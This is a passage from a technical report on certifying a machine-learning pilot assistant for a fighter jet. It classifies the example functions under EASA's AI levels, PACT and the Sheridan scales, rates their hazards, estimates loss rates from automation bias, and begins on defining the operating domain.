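If the makers changed F2 so that it normally lists three manoeuvres but shows only the best one when a missile is close, it would still be 1B under EASA's wording, because a 1B system may show a subset of the options and the pilot can still refuse the one shown. In any case, the level cannot change in mid-flight.

The pilot's choice has changed a good deal, though. A pilot given three manoeuvres and half a minute can compare them and may notice that one leads towards a second missile battery, while a pilot given one manoeuvre and three seconds will usually take it. EASA bases the level on who has the final say and does not consider at this point how well the pilot can exercise it. An explanation would help in principle, but EASA sees no benefit in giving one in real time when the situation is time-critical.

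A countdown would change the level. If F2 started F3 automatically unless the pilot objected within two seconds, the assistant would make the decision and the pilot could veto it. An applicant might argue for 2A because EASA expects systems at that level to allow a veto, but this argument works only if two seconds is long enough for the pilot to check the decision. Otherwise, the decision is no longer directed, and the applicant should assume at least 2B.

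#### A manoeuvre that the pilot has approved

F3 and the radio tuner both act after the pilot approves, yet F3 is Level 2A and the tuner is Level 1B. The best explanation is that the tuner's learned part has finished by then, and ordinary avionics set the frequency, which can be done in only one way. F3's learned part starts after approval and still has to choose how hard to pull and when to roll out.

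If this is right, the makers could lower F3's level by replacing its network with a conventional autopilot that flew a few standard turns. F2 would pick a turn, the pilot would approve it and the autopilot would fly it, which might qualify as 1B. The pilot would notice little difference. But this arrangement could also fit EASA's example of automatic approach configuration, which EASA places at 2A. The doubt rule therefore favours 2A until the authority agrees otherwise.

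The level also depends on when the pilot approves. A pilot who presses a switch as the missile approaches is making a decision about that missile. If the pilot instead arms F3 before take-off to react to any missile within ten miles, the pilot has approved a policy, and F3 decides when it applies. That version would be 2B or higher because it takes decisions without approval, even though the manoeuvre is the same.

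#### A manoeuvre too fast to stop

Suppose F3 can also fly a last-moment turn when the missile is two seconds away. The aircraft reaches its full load in under a second. The manoeuvre is nearly over by the time the pilot has noticed that the turn is wrong and moved the stick.

This version does not fit Level 2, which EASA reserves for systems where the human can intervene in every decision or action. The pilot can intervene in the decision by not pressing the switch, but under both directed and supervised oversight, EASA also requires the ability to intervene in every action. Level 3A is a poor fit too, because no alert could reach the pilot in time. Level 3B assumes that no human is involved, but this pilot is in the cockpit and pressed the switch a second earlier.

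The doubt rule would take the applicant to Level 3, for which Issue 2 has no guidance. There are several ways to avoid that:

- The makers could restrict F3 to manoeuvres that start early enough for the pilot to stop them. That would require a judgement about how much time an override needs, and would give up the turns that might save the aircraft at the last moment.
- They could have conventional software fly the last-moment turn. It would then have no AI level at all, because EASA classifies only systems with machine learning, but it would still need a safety assessment.
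- They could wait for the Level 3 guidance and propose delegated oversight, with an independent monitor in the pilot's place.

The second option shows that the scheme covers only learned systems. A conventional program could put the aircraft into a violent turn that nobody can stop and still have no level, while a network that just sorts a list is Level 1A. The levels help allocate extra scrutiny to learned systems, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous an automatic action is.

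### What a higher level costs the applicant

In civil aviation, most of the extra work at higher levels concerns the human. EASA summarises the expected changes as follows.

| Level | Change in how the human works with the system | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | None | None beyond existing rules for cockpit design |
| 1B | Medium | Explanations that help the human decide |
| 2A | Medium | Feedback on decisions and actions, and clearly defined roles |
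| 2B | High | Shared situation awareness, two-way communication and live changes to the division of tasks |

For F1, the applicant would mainly show that the display is clear and discourages mistakes, as with any new display. For F2, the applicant would also have to decide what explanation the pilot needs, how detailed it should be and when to give it. A short reason next to the recommendation, such as "turn right, missile from left", might be all the pilot can use, with the full reasoning available after landing. For F3, the applicant would add feedback on what the manoeuvre is doing and show that the pilot can intervene in time. EASA asks for timely intervention but doesn't set a number of seconds.

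The largest step is to 2B. EASA wrote nine objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, with collaborating systems in mind. Such a system has to build its own picture of the situation, share it with the human and change it at the human's request. For example, a pilot who knows that a contact is a decoy needs a way to tell the assistant. The assistant also has to offer better solutions and argue for them, respond when the human rejects them, and detect the human's poor decisions when time is short. To detect such decisions, it could monitor signs such as the pace of the pilot's inputs or stress in the pilot's voice.

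F4 moves tasks in real time, which puts it at 2B, but it shares very little with the pilot. When it took the radar in the engagement described earlier, its only message was a line on the display. The classification is useful here because it exposes a weakness in the design, which gives F4 the authority of a collaborator without the communication that EASA expects from one.

Some of the nine objectives, however, are out of proportion to F4. EASA wrote them for something like a full virtual co-pilot, and a function that hands over a radar has little need to argue about tactics. The applicant could ask the military authority to waive those objectives in the MCRI and keep the ones about shared awareness. Alternatively, it could give F4 a fixed plan, under which the assistant always takes the radar when F3 starts and returns it when F3 stops. The assistant would then be 2A and pilots could learn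 the plan in training, but it would sometimes take the radar from a pilot who was coping well.

A higher level also makes it more likely that the applicant will need an extra layer of protection, such as a run-time monitor. EASA lists the AI level as one factor in that decision, along with how critical the component is and how much service experience exists.

### The incentive to classify low

An applicant that can justify a lower level saves a good deal of work, and perhaps years. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. Mitchell advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now. A military authority is not tied to that timetable, but it will matter to a manufacturer that also sells to airlines.

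The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that might give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It would presumably have little objection in principle to F1 or F2 but would object strongly to F4. Its position could lead manufacturers to give their systems less authority, or just to call them advisory without reducing that authority.

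Reducing a system's authority is a good outcome, but it is bad to describe a system as advisory when pilots have no time to do anything but agree. F2 is where this could most easily happen. EASA told the aviation directors that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it suggests asking applicants whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

A low classification removes only some of the certification work. EASA told Halldale that it classifies AI systems by authority and treats safety impact as an additional criterion. The severity of a failure therefore still counts at every level, and for now EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. A 1A system can be safety-critical, and F1 may well be, since a missile missing from its list could kill the pilot. An applicant who gets F2 down to 1B would still have to develop it with the rigour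 that the severity of its failures requires. The applicant would mostly avoid the work on feedback, intervention and shared awareness, which is probably the most dangerous work to skip for a single-seat fighter under attack.

The authority can test a claimed level instead of relying on the applicant's description. For F2, it could put squadron pilots in a simulator, mix plainly bad recommendations with good ones, and count how many of the bad ones the pilots reject in the three seconds available. If they reject most of them, the pilots are deciding and 1B is fair. If they follow nearly all of them, F2 is in effect choosing the manoeuvre, and the authority would have good reason to ask for 2A or 2B.

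## Recording who may decide: PACT, the Sheridan scales and the EASA levels

The example assistant is a Level 2B system throughout every sortie, whether F3 is flying the aircraft or the pilot has switched F3 off. But an assessor also has to know who may start an evasive turn at a given moment, and whether that changes when the fighter is short of fuel or the pilot is overloaded. The project therefore needs a second record, kept task by task. Researchers have been devising scales that could be used for this since the 1970s, and in about 2000 a British team designed one specifically for fighter cockpits.

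### Ten steps and four stages

The best-known scale comes from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. An operator on a ship can move each joint of a mechanical arm on the seabed, or can tell the computer to pick up an object and leave the movements to it. The scale divides the range between full human control and full computer control into ten steps. Most later writers use the shortened version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

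1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts, and ignores the human.

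The scale combines several things that can vary separately. Steps 2 to 4 are about the number of options, steps 5 and 6 about what the human has to do to allow or prevent an action, and steps 7 to 9 about what the human is told afterwards. A program could wait for approval before every turn and then report on the turn only if asked, which would put it at step 5 for approval and step 8 for reporting. The scale is also about choosing actions, so F1, which only ranks threats, has no obvious place on it.

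Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with some of this by giving a system four levels of automation instead of one, with a separate level for each of the stages that EASA later borrowed (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting). To choose each level, they proposed that the designer first ask how it would affect the human's workload, awareness, vigilance and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong decision would be. On this basis they were more willing to automate information handling than to automate decisions in dangerous work. That advice is hard to apply to missile defence, where the danger is a reason to leave the decision with the pilot but there is little time to make it.

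### PACT: contracts between pilot and aircraft

PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) came out of the Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year research project for the UK Ministry of Defence. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) describes how it works. PACT has three modes (commanded, assisted and automatic), and the assisted mode has four levels, making six levels in all. The team named the assisted levels after the army's categories of support so that military users would find them familiar.

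| PACT level | What the aircraft may do | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing by itself | No action |
| 1, At Call | Advise when asked | No action |
| 2, Advisory | Advise without being asked | No action |
| 3, In Support | Advise, then act if the pilot authorises it | No action |
| 4, Direct Support | Announce an action and carry it out unless the pilot revokes it | The aircraft acts |
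| 5, Automatic | Act, though the pilot can interrupt | The aircraft acts |

The pilot assigns a level to each task, and each assignment is a "contract" that limits what the aircraft may do. There are four ways to set a task's level. The pilot may have a standing preference, choose a level while planning the mission, or change it in flight by voice, touch screen or switches on the throttle and stick. The aircraft can also change the level itself, under rules the pilot agreed to beforehand.

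One contract in the project's demonstration covered chaff, the clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. Its default was level 5. In certain circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff was left, the level could fall to 4, 2 or 0. The cockpit display showed the current level and the permitted alternatives, and the pilot could call up the conditions for each change.

Taylor and colleagues follow a lone strike aircraft through a scripted mission to show the contracts at work. As the aircraft leaves its target, it detects a missile radar. Jamming is at level 3, so the aircraft offers to jam and waits. The turn away from the threat is at level 2, so the aircraft advises it and the pilot flies it. A second missile then explodes nearby, and the aircraft loses so much fuel that it has to divert. The pilot stares at the map, ignores advice to drop the external tanks and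 lets the aircraft lose height. Sensors on the pilot suggest stress and overload. Under rules agreed before take-off, jamming and flares go up from level 3 to 4, so they will work even if the pilot does not respond. The missile-avoidance manoeuvre goes down from 3 to 2 because fuel is short. A single level for the whole aircraft could not describe this, since the aircraft gains authority over some tasks and loses it over another at almost the same time.

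There is little evidence that PACT would work in a squadron. A Royal Air Force (RAF) test pilot flew the scripted events repeatedly and successfully, but one expert following a script cannot show that ordinary pilots will remember which contracts are in force. The published script also contains an apparent mistake that would worry an assessor. In two versions where the pilot is more severely disoriented, jamming drops from level 3 to level 2, although the paper's table of countermeasures sets it at level 4. In a real aircraft, the system would then advise a disoriented pilot to jam but would not do the jamming itself.

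### Where the schemes line up

| Arrangement | Ten-step scale | PACT | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot does everything | 1 | 0 | None |
| The machine organises information | No clear step | No clear level | 1A |
| The machine advises when asked | 2 to 4 | 1 | 1B |
| The machine advises without being asked | 2 to 4 | 2 | 1B |
| The machine acts if the pilot consents | 5 | 3 | 2A, sometimes 1B |
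| The machine acts unless the pilot vetoes | 6 | 4 | 2A or 2B |
| The machine acts and the pilot can interrupt | 7 to 9, roughly | 5 | 2A, 2B or 3A |
| The machine acts and nobody can intervene | 10 | None | 3B |

The most important difference between the schemes is whether they separate consent from veto. The Sheridan scale does so between steps 5 and 6, and PACT between levels 3 and 4, but EASA does not. F3, which waits for the pilot to press a switch, is Level 2A, and so is an automatic landing system that continues to the runway unless the pilot climbs away. Consent and veto differ most when the pilot does nothing. A veto arrangement may save the aircraft if the pilot has blacked out, but it will also fly a turn that nobody has checked if the pilot is busy with another threat and has not read F2's advice.

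EASA also separates supporting a decision from carrying it out, so F2 is 1B and F3 is 2A. In PACT, recommending a manoeuvre and flying it with permission are parts of one task at level 3. A project that copied its EASA classification into a PACT record line by line would list F3 at level 3 and F2 at level 2, and a reader might think the pilot had worked out the turn that F3 flies. A single entry for choosing and flying a defensive manoeuvre, naming both functions, would be clearer.

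The schemes also differ in how they account for time. An EASA level reflects the most the system can ever do. A step on the ten-step scale can describe a single moment, but the scale does not record who may move the system to another step. PACT records this because its contract includes the conditions for a change.

### F3 on the way in and on the way home

Suppose the makers of the example assistant add a contract modelled on the British one. F3 is normally at PACT 3, but it drops to PACT 2 when the fighter has less fuel than it needs to reach base. On the way in, at 30,000 feet with plenty of fuel, F2 recommends a turn, the pilot presses the switch and F3 flies it. On the way home, the fighter is below that minimum when another missile appears. F2 still recommends a turn, but the pilot has to fly it and can choose a gentler one.

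| | On the way in | On the way home |
|---|---|---|
| PACT level | 3 | 2 |
| Ten-step scale | 5 | 4 |
| Four-stage profile | One suggested decision, automatic action | One suggested decision, manual action |
| EASA level of F3 | 2A | 2A |
| EASA level of the whole assistant | 2B | 2B |

The change creates a hazard by taking authority away from the machine. A pilot who has forgotten the fuel rule may press the switch and wait for the aircraft to turn, with perhaps three seconds to notice that it hasn't. The contract also has to cover the case in which fuel passes the threshold while F3 is in the middle of a hard turn, when handing the aircraft back to the pilot would probably be worse than using the extra fuel.

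An authority that tracked only the assistant's overall level could miss a change in the other direction. If F3 were set to PACT 4 on the way in at a squadron's request, the aircraft would turn by itself unless the pilot objected. F3 might then be 2B instead of 2A, but the assistant as a whole is already 2B because of F4. Its overall level would stay the same even though the turn no longer needed the pilot's approval.

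### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy. The Board wanted a framework that starts from the capability a system is meant to support, identifies which cognitive responsibilities go to the human and which to the computer, and makes design trade-offs visible. It thought levels drew attention to the machine, when the results depend on the machine and its operators together.

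The Board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to criticise the idea further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The myths they list include the beliefs that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels are a sound scientific basis for planning development. They distinguish a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom to act without permission. Raising F3 from PACT 3 to PACT 4 would give it more freedom but would not improve its flying or its ability to detect a hillside.

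Another myth is that a machine can take over a human's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In the example engagement, F4 took over the radar and lost track of one of the two hostile aircraft the pilot had been following. A record showing the radar at PACT 5 would have been accurate but would have given no warning of this.

Defenders of levels have replied on practical grounds. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) responds to Kaber's doubts about whether the four-stage model helps designers, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of a trade-off model can meet some of them. This model counts a system as more automated if it has a higher level at any stage or automates later stages. More automation generally helps people while it works and leaves them worse off when it fails. Applied to F3, the model predicts that moving from consent to veto would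 save more aircraft when F2's advice is right and lose more when it is wrong. A simulator trial could test that prediction, so the levels have some use in design, although the model does not give the size of either effect.

EASA uses levels for a more administrative reason. It has to decide how much work to require of applicants in every branch of aviation, and it needs a few stable categories to do that.

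The critics are probably right that a single number describes an aircraft poorly, and that a higher number is not in itself progress. Their objections apply less to PACT when a project uses it as a register of permissions, because each entry then covers one task under stated conditions. This is close to the division of responsibilities that the Board wanted. However, the register needs an extra column to record how one task affects another.

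### What the assessor should ask for

The record fits naturally in the concept of operations, the document in which the applicant describes how people will use the system. Under objective CO-04, EASA expects this document to set out how tasks are divided between human and machine, with scenarios, including some in which the system performs badly. EASA also expects each task to belong to exactly one of them at any time. For F3, the entry might look like this.

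| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Choose and fly a defensive manoeuvre (F2 recommends, F3 flies) |
| Normal level | PACT 3 |
| If the pilot does nothing | No turn |
| Permitted changes | Down to PACT 2 when fuel is below the minimum to reach base; never up to 4 or 5 |
| Who can make the change | The pilot, or a written fuel rule; not F4 |
| If the change falls due during a turn | F3 completes the turn first |
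| What the pilot sees and hears | A spoken warning, and "advice only" beside each recommendation |
| Effects on other tasks | The load of the turn may lead F4 to take the radar |

The assessor can check the entries in a simulator by triggering the fuel rule, stopping the scenario and asking pilots what will happen if they press the switch and if they do nothing. If many of them answer wrongly, the contract is too complicated or the display is too easy to miss. The aircraft should also log every change of level with its time and cause. EASA already wants AI systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. If the fighter did not turn, an investigator would need to know whether F3 had failed or was not allowed to act.

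The applicant should keep the number of contracts small. Four tasks with six possible levels each give 1,296 combinations, far more than a pilot could remember or a test team could fly. The record should list the few combinations the applicant intends to use, and the software should reject all others.

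## Rating the consequences of wrong or missing advice

Once the applicant has recorded who may decide what, engineers do a functional hazard assessment to determine how much harm each function could cause if it goes wrong. Under EASA's current guidance, a severe rating can keep a learned function off the aircraft.

The engineers start from functions because they may not have chosen the parts yet. For each function, they consider four failures: the function stops, gives a wrong result and warns the pilot, gives the right result too late, or gives a wrong result without warning. They rate each failure only by its effect, so one that would destroy the aircraft is catastrophic however rare. Capdevila Llompart followed the same sequence for her tanker refuelling aid, from failure conditions to assurance levels.

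EASA expects applicants to carry out the assessment in the context of the concept of operations. If F1's rating depends on the pilot also hearing the warning receiver, the concept of operations has to include that assumption, because a later change to the cockpit could make it untrue.

### Severity classes and probability targets

The civil classes for large airliners come from AMC 25.1309, the guidance that accompanies EASA's rules on aircraft systems. Each class has a target for how often a single failure condition may occur and usually leads to a particular development assurance level.

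| Severity | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | Below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra workload, possibly injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | C |
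| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | Below 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

Regulators derived the strictest target from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one accident caused by system failure per ten million flight hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, or one accident per billion flight hours.

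These definitions fit a single-seat fighter badly because no failure on board can kill several occupants. A military project therefore needs its own definition of a catastrophe, normally the loss of the aircraft or the death of the pilot.

The US military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, has four severity categories: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. A single death is catastrophic, and so is damage of $10 million or more, so losing almost any modern fighter is catastrophic even if the pilot ejects safely. The lowest probability band for a hazard that still exists is "improbable", generally less than one in a million, and the programme has to define the exposure, such as flight hours or the life of the aircraft. A programme can continue with a catastrophic hazard that is more likely than this if a sufficiently senior official formally accepts the risk, an option that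 a civil applicant doesn't normally have.

In the UK, Regulatory Article 1230 sets a design target of about one aircraft lost per million flying hours from all technical faults combined. This allows about ten times as many losses as the comparable airliner figure of one per ten million hours. If the British target is divided equally among 100 failure conditions, each is allowed one loss per 100 million hours. Even after meeting the target, the applicant must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Germany does not appear to publish a general figure for combat aircraft. A German project would agree its figures with the Luftfahrtamt when it tailors the EMACC handbook to the aircraft type.

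Safety targets for fighters allow more risk than those for airliners, partly because fighters fly lower and manoeuvre harder, and partly because they carry few people, who usually have ejection seats. These targets exclude losses to enemy fire.

### Ratings for F1 to F3

The table rates three of the example assistant's functions during a missile attack, before the designers add any protection around the networks.

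| Function | Stops | Wrong, with a warning | Late | Wrong, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ranks threats | The pilot uses the warning receiver. **Minor** | The pilot ignores the list. **Minor** | The pilot has less time to turn. **Major** | A missile is missing from the list, and the pilot deals with a distant fighter first. **Hazardous** |
| F2, recommends a manoeuvre | The pilot chooses a turn unaided. **Major** | The pilot discards the advice and chooses unaided. **Major** | The recommended turn no longer defeats the missile. **Hazardous** | The turn leads into the ground or towards a second missile battery. **Catastrophic** |
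| F3, flies the manoeuvre | The pilot flies the turn. **Major** | The pilot takes over in the middle of a hard turn. **Hazardous** | The aircraft turns too late to be sure of escaping. **Hazardous** | The aircraft hits a hillside or breaks up. **Catastrophic** |

F1's worst failure is hazardous rather than catastrophic only because the warning receiver sounds its own alarm. This alarm protects the pilot if F1 ranks a missile wrongly, but not if F1 depends on the receiver for its data and the receiver doesn't detect the missile, because both will then miss it. EASA tells applicants who rely on two independent items to check that the two items' errors are uncorrelated.

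The ratings also depend on whether the missile is real. On a training flight, a simulated missile missing from F1's list harms nobody, so F1's whole row falls to minor or below. F2 and F3 remain catastrophic because the aircraft can still hit the ground. An authority that rated only peacetime flying would treat F1 much as de Cacqueray and colleagues' assessment treated the drone's target finder, which it rated level E. It would be better to rate each function for both peacetime and combat, and to record whether certification or qualification covers the deaths that occur only in combat. The armed service may still accept the combat risk, but would then do so knowingly.

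### Will the pilot notice?

Applicants can argue for a milder rating because F2 only gives advice. They can say that the pilot will notice a bad recommendation and do something else, so the worst result is a little extra workload. If the authority agrees, the rating of F2's worst failure drops from catastrophic to minor, and its assurance level drops from A to D.

The argument that the pilot will catch an error is sound when the pilot has another source of information, enough time to compare the two and some reason to look. All of these conditions hold when a threat display goes blank, but probably none do when the assistant recommends a plausible but wrong turn three seconds before the pilot has to act. Boeing made a similar assumption about how quickly pilots would correct a fault in the 737 MAX.

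EASA already draws this distinction for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output for safety without verifying it, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For F2, the same test would depend on whether pilots check the recommended turn, not merely on whether they are free to reject it.

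Experimental evidence suggests that people check less when they have an aid. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without one missed 3%. Fighter pilots are far better trained than these students but have less time, so the figures cannot be transferred to F2. Still, the experiment shows that the mere presence of an aid can greatly change the chance of catching an error.

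MIL-STD-882E deals with advice more directly than the civil classes do. Software that informs an operator's decision, where no action is needed to avoid an accident, counts as "influential". Software whose display requires an immediate, predetermined action to prevent an accident counts as "semi-autonomous", as does software that controls hazardous equipment. For a catastrophic hazard, semi-autonomous software needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, while influential software needs no analysis of design or code. F2 fits neither definition exactly, because the pilot chooses among turns instead of following a fixed drill. However, a recommendation with three seconds left seems closer to semi-autonomous.

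### What reliance does to the loss rate

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the pilot:

loss rate = activations per hour × error rate × miss rate × fatality rate

The error rate is the share of F2's recommendations that are dangerously wrong. The miss rate is the share of those errors that the pilot fails to catch, and the fatality rate is the share of missed errors that destroy the aircraft. Suppose F2 gives advice twice per flight hour, one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, pilots miss one error in ten, and one missed error in 100 destroys the aircraft. The expected loss rate is then 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 2 aircraft per million flight hours.

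After a year of good advice, the pilots might stop checking it and miss 90% of errors. The loss rate would then rise to 18 per million hours, even though the software had not changed. Losses could rise even with better software. If the makers halved F2's error rate and pilots checked less as a result, missing 40% of errors instead of 10%, losses would double to 4 per million hours.

All of these figures are too high for a British fighter, for which the target is about one aircraft lost per million hours from all technical faults combined. To bring F2 down to one-hundredth of that target, the makers would have to reduce its error rate to one in 200,000 if pilots miss a tenth of errors, and to one in 1.8 million if they miss nine-tenths. Showing the first rate with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 independent test engagements without an error, and the second about 5.4 million. MIL-STD-882E's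 example bands class both 2 and 18 losses per million hours as "remote", so a record of the band alone would not show the difference.

#### Where the error rate comes from

EASA wants a failure rate for a learned component wherever the safety case is quantitative, although engineers do not normally assign one to software. The applicant chooses a measure that matches the hazard, such as how often F2 recommends a turn into the ground. The applicant then measures that rate on the development data, adds a margin because models usually do worse on new data, and adjusts for any conventional software that filters out bad outputs. If F2 makes the error in 6 of 10,000 development engagements and the margin adds 4 more, the error rate before filtering is 0.001.

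EASA warns that such rates are averages and accepts that they are difficult to link to the probabilities in a safety assessment. The UK's Military Aviation Authority expects the safety case to include the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of the risk.

Averages are especially misleading here because F2's errors and the pilot's lapses are likely to coincide. Suppose that one activation in ten comes when several threats have overloaded the pilot. In those activations, F2 is wrong 0.91% of the time and the pilot would miss 91% of errors. In the rest, F2 is wrong 0.01% of the time and the pilot would miss 1%. Averaged over all activations, the error rate is 0.001 and the miss rate is 0.1, as before. But about nine in ten errors come when the pilot is overloaded, so the loss rate is about 17 per million hours instead of 2. The applicant therefore has to measure the miss rate in the situations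 where F2 goes wrong.

The calculation also doesn't cover missing advice. If F2 gives no advice during an attack, it has not activated, so this failure needs a separate line that starts from the number of attacks per hour. The fatality rate on that line could be far higher than one in 100, because the pilot may not be turning at all.

### Evidence for the miss rate

The simulator trial that tests F2's claimed AI level could also measure how often pilots miss bad recommendations, if the workload is realistic and the ones shown are errors F2 made during development. A test pilot who knows the trial's purpose will be looking for errors, and crude errors planted by the test team are easier to catch than a network's own mistakes, which often look reasonable.

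Errors in the trial have to be rare, because a pilot who sees a bad recommendation every few minutes will start checking all of them, and the measured miss rate will be too low. One solution is to let each pilot use F2 for many engagements in which it is right, then insert one error and count only the pilot's response to that error. If 60 pilots take part and 6 miss the error, the best estimate of the miss rate is 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.2. The applicant should use the upper end, which doubles the calculated loss rate to 4 per million hours. Without a trial, the safe assumption is that pilots miss every error.

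The result holds only for pilots whose experience with the assistant is similar to that of the pilots in the trial. Pilots who have used F2 for an afternoon have had little time to start relying on it, so the applicant should repeat the trial with pilots who have used it for months, even if this has to happen after the aircraft enters service.

#### When to reopen the rating

EASA proposes two objectives for checking whether design assumptions still hold. Under SA-02, the applicant would identify the data the aircraft must record so that engineers can make these checks. Under SA-03, the applicant would set the measures, thresholds and evaluation periods before the system enters service. EASA mainly has operating conditions in mind, but the objectives also apply to the miss rate, because it is a design assumption.

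A fleet of 40 fighters, each flying 200 hours a year, would receive about 16,000 recommendations from F2 and, at the assumed error rate, 16 of them would be wrong. Analysts would have to find these errors by replaying the recordings after landing. If pilots still miss a tenth of errors, one or two of the 16 would be expected to get past them. Five missed errors might be a reasonable threshold for suspecting a change, since at that miss rate chance alone would produce five or more in fewer than 2% of years. If the miss rate were 0.9, the analysts would find about 14 missed errors, so even this small sample would be enough to detect a large change.

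The applicant should also reopen the rating after any accident or near miss in which the pilot followed wrong advice, and after changes that affect how pilots check advice, such as a new display or shorter training. If a squadron starts using F2 at low level, the fatality rate changes because pilots have less room to recover from a wrong turn. If the new figures no longer support the old rating, the authority could restrict F2 to higher altitudes while the makers improve it.

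### EASA's caps on learned components

For now, EASA limits how critical a learned component may be, because it has little operating experience with its guidance and lacks accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives. It will accept no supervised-learning items at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only DAL D, partly because methods for predicting how such models perform on new data are less mature. The limits apply to the whole "AI/ML constituent", EASA's term for the network together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

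The applicant can sometimes meet the cap by dividing a function between independent parts. Under ARP4754B, the industry standard that EASA names for allocating levels, a function whose failure could be catastrophic can have one part at level A and an independent part as low as C. F3's network could therefore be at C if a conventional monitor at A stops the aircraft from hitting the ground or exceeding its structural limits. The network could not be at any other level, because ARP4754B allows nothing lower than C and EASA allows nothing higher. The monitor must be outside the constituent, which may not contain level A items.

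EASA adds that applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items within a constituent. The most natural reading still allows a division between the constituent and an outside monitor. On a stricter reading, F3's network would inherit level A from its function and the cap would exclude it, so the applicant should settle in the MCRI which reading applies.

| Function | Level of the network alone | Possible level with outside protection | Result under the caps |
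|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | B | C, if the warning receiver is truly independent | Excluded alone, possible with the receiver |
| F2 | A | C for turns into the ground, if a conventional program checks the terrain | Excluded alone; the terrain check does not prevent a turn towards a second battery |
| F3 | A | C, with a monitor at level A | Excluded alone, possible with the monitor |

Even where the table says "possible" for F3, there is a further problem, because F2 and F3 use reinforcement learning, which Issue 2 does not cover. A military authority could apply the limit for supervised learning to them, or it could decide that the evidence is as immature as for unsupervised learning and allow only level D, which would rule out F3 even with its monitor. The level D limit for unsupervised learning also matters for F4, because losing track of a hostile aircraft during a handover is at least a major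 failure, which calls for level C. F4's workload estimator could qualify if its makers trained it on labelled examples, but not if it found its own patterns in unlabelled recordings of pilots' heart rates.

#### Relief for a net safety benefit

The net safety benefit in Proposed Issue 3 might help an applicant. According to mefby, it could lower a system's level by one, but not below a fixed floor, and an EASA governance board would decide whether the system had earned the reduction. EASA did not mention the idea when it announced the draft, so the applicant should check the draft itself for where the floor is, which failure conditions qualify, and whether the caps apply before or after the reduction.

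On this account, F2 and F3 would gain nothing, because their worst failures are catastrophic. F1 could drop from B to C and so come within the limit for supervised learning without relying on the warning receiver. But the applicant would need to show that F1 saves aircraft because pilots act on its ranking, while its hazardous rating assumes that they still respond to the receiver's alarm when the ranking is wrong. Closer reliance on F1 would support the claimed benefit but make that response less likely. A single simulator trial should therefore measure both the benefit and the miss rate with the same pilots. Otherwise, the applicant could take the benefit from pilots who trust F1 and the miss rate from pilots who do not.

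## Defining the operating domain when an enemy tries to deceive the system

Error rates and miss rates hold only for the conditions in which they were measured, so the applicant has to define those conditions. EASA asks for two definitions. The operational domain (OD) sets out the conditions in which the whole system has to work, such as altitudes, weather and regions. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component (EASA's "AI/ML constituent"). It lists the parameters that affect the component, their ranges, how values are distributed within those ranges, and how the parameters depend on each other.

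Engineers already record operating conditions for aircraft equipment, but EASA considers the usual practice too informal for learned components. Reviewers cannot trace a requirement to F1's weights, so they trace it to data. If F1 has to rank eight threats at once, its design domain must include eight simultaneous threats, the datasets must contain enough such engagements, and the test results must show how well F1 ranked the threats.

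The design domain is only a partial substitute for tracing, because it specifies where F1 has to work but not what F1 should do there. The pilots who labelled the data supply the right answers. Using the design domain this way also assumes that the inputs F1 receives in service come from the same distribution as the data its makers used. Generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new data, need the same assumption. A civil applicant can often justify it, because weather does not change in response to the software's weaknesses. It is harder to justify in combat, where an enemy changes tactics to exploit them.

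### A design domain for F1

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives applicants little help in turning conditions for the whole system into a design domain. The paper proposes a method that adapts a table format from a standard for automated driving. Each row gives a condition and marks it as included or excluded. For the learned component, further columns record the expected distribution and the sensor that supplies the value. Developers assume that any condition missing from the table does not affect the system, and have to check this assumption later.

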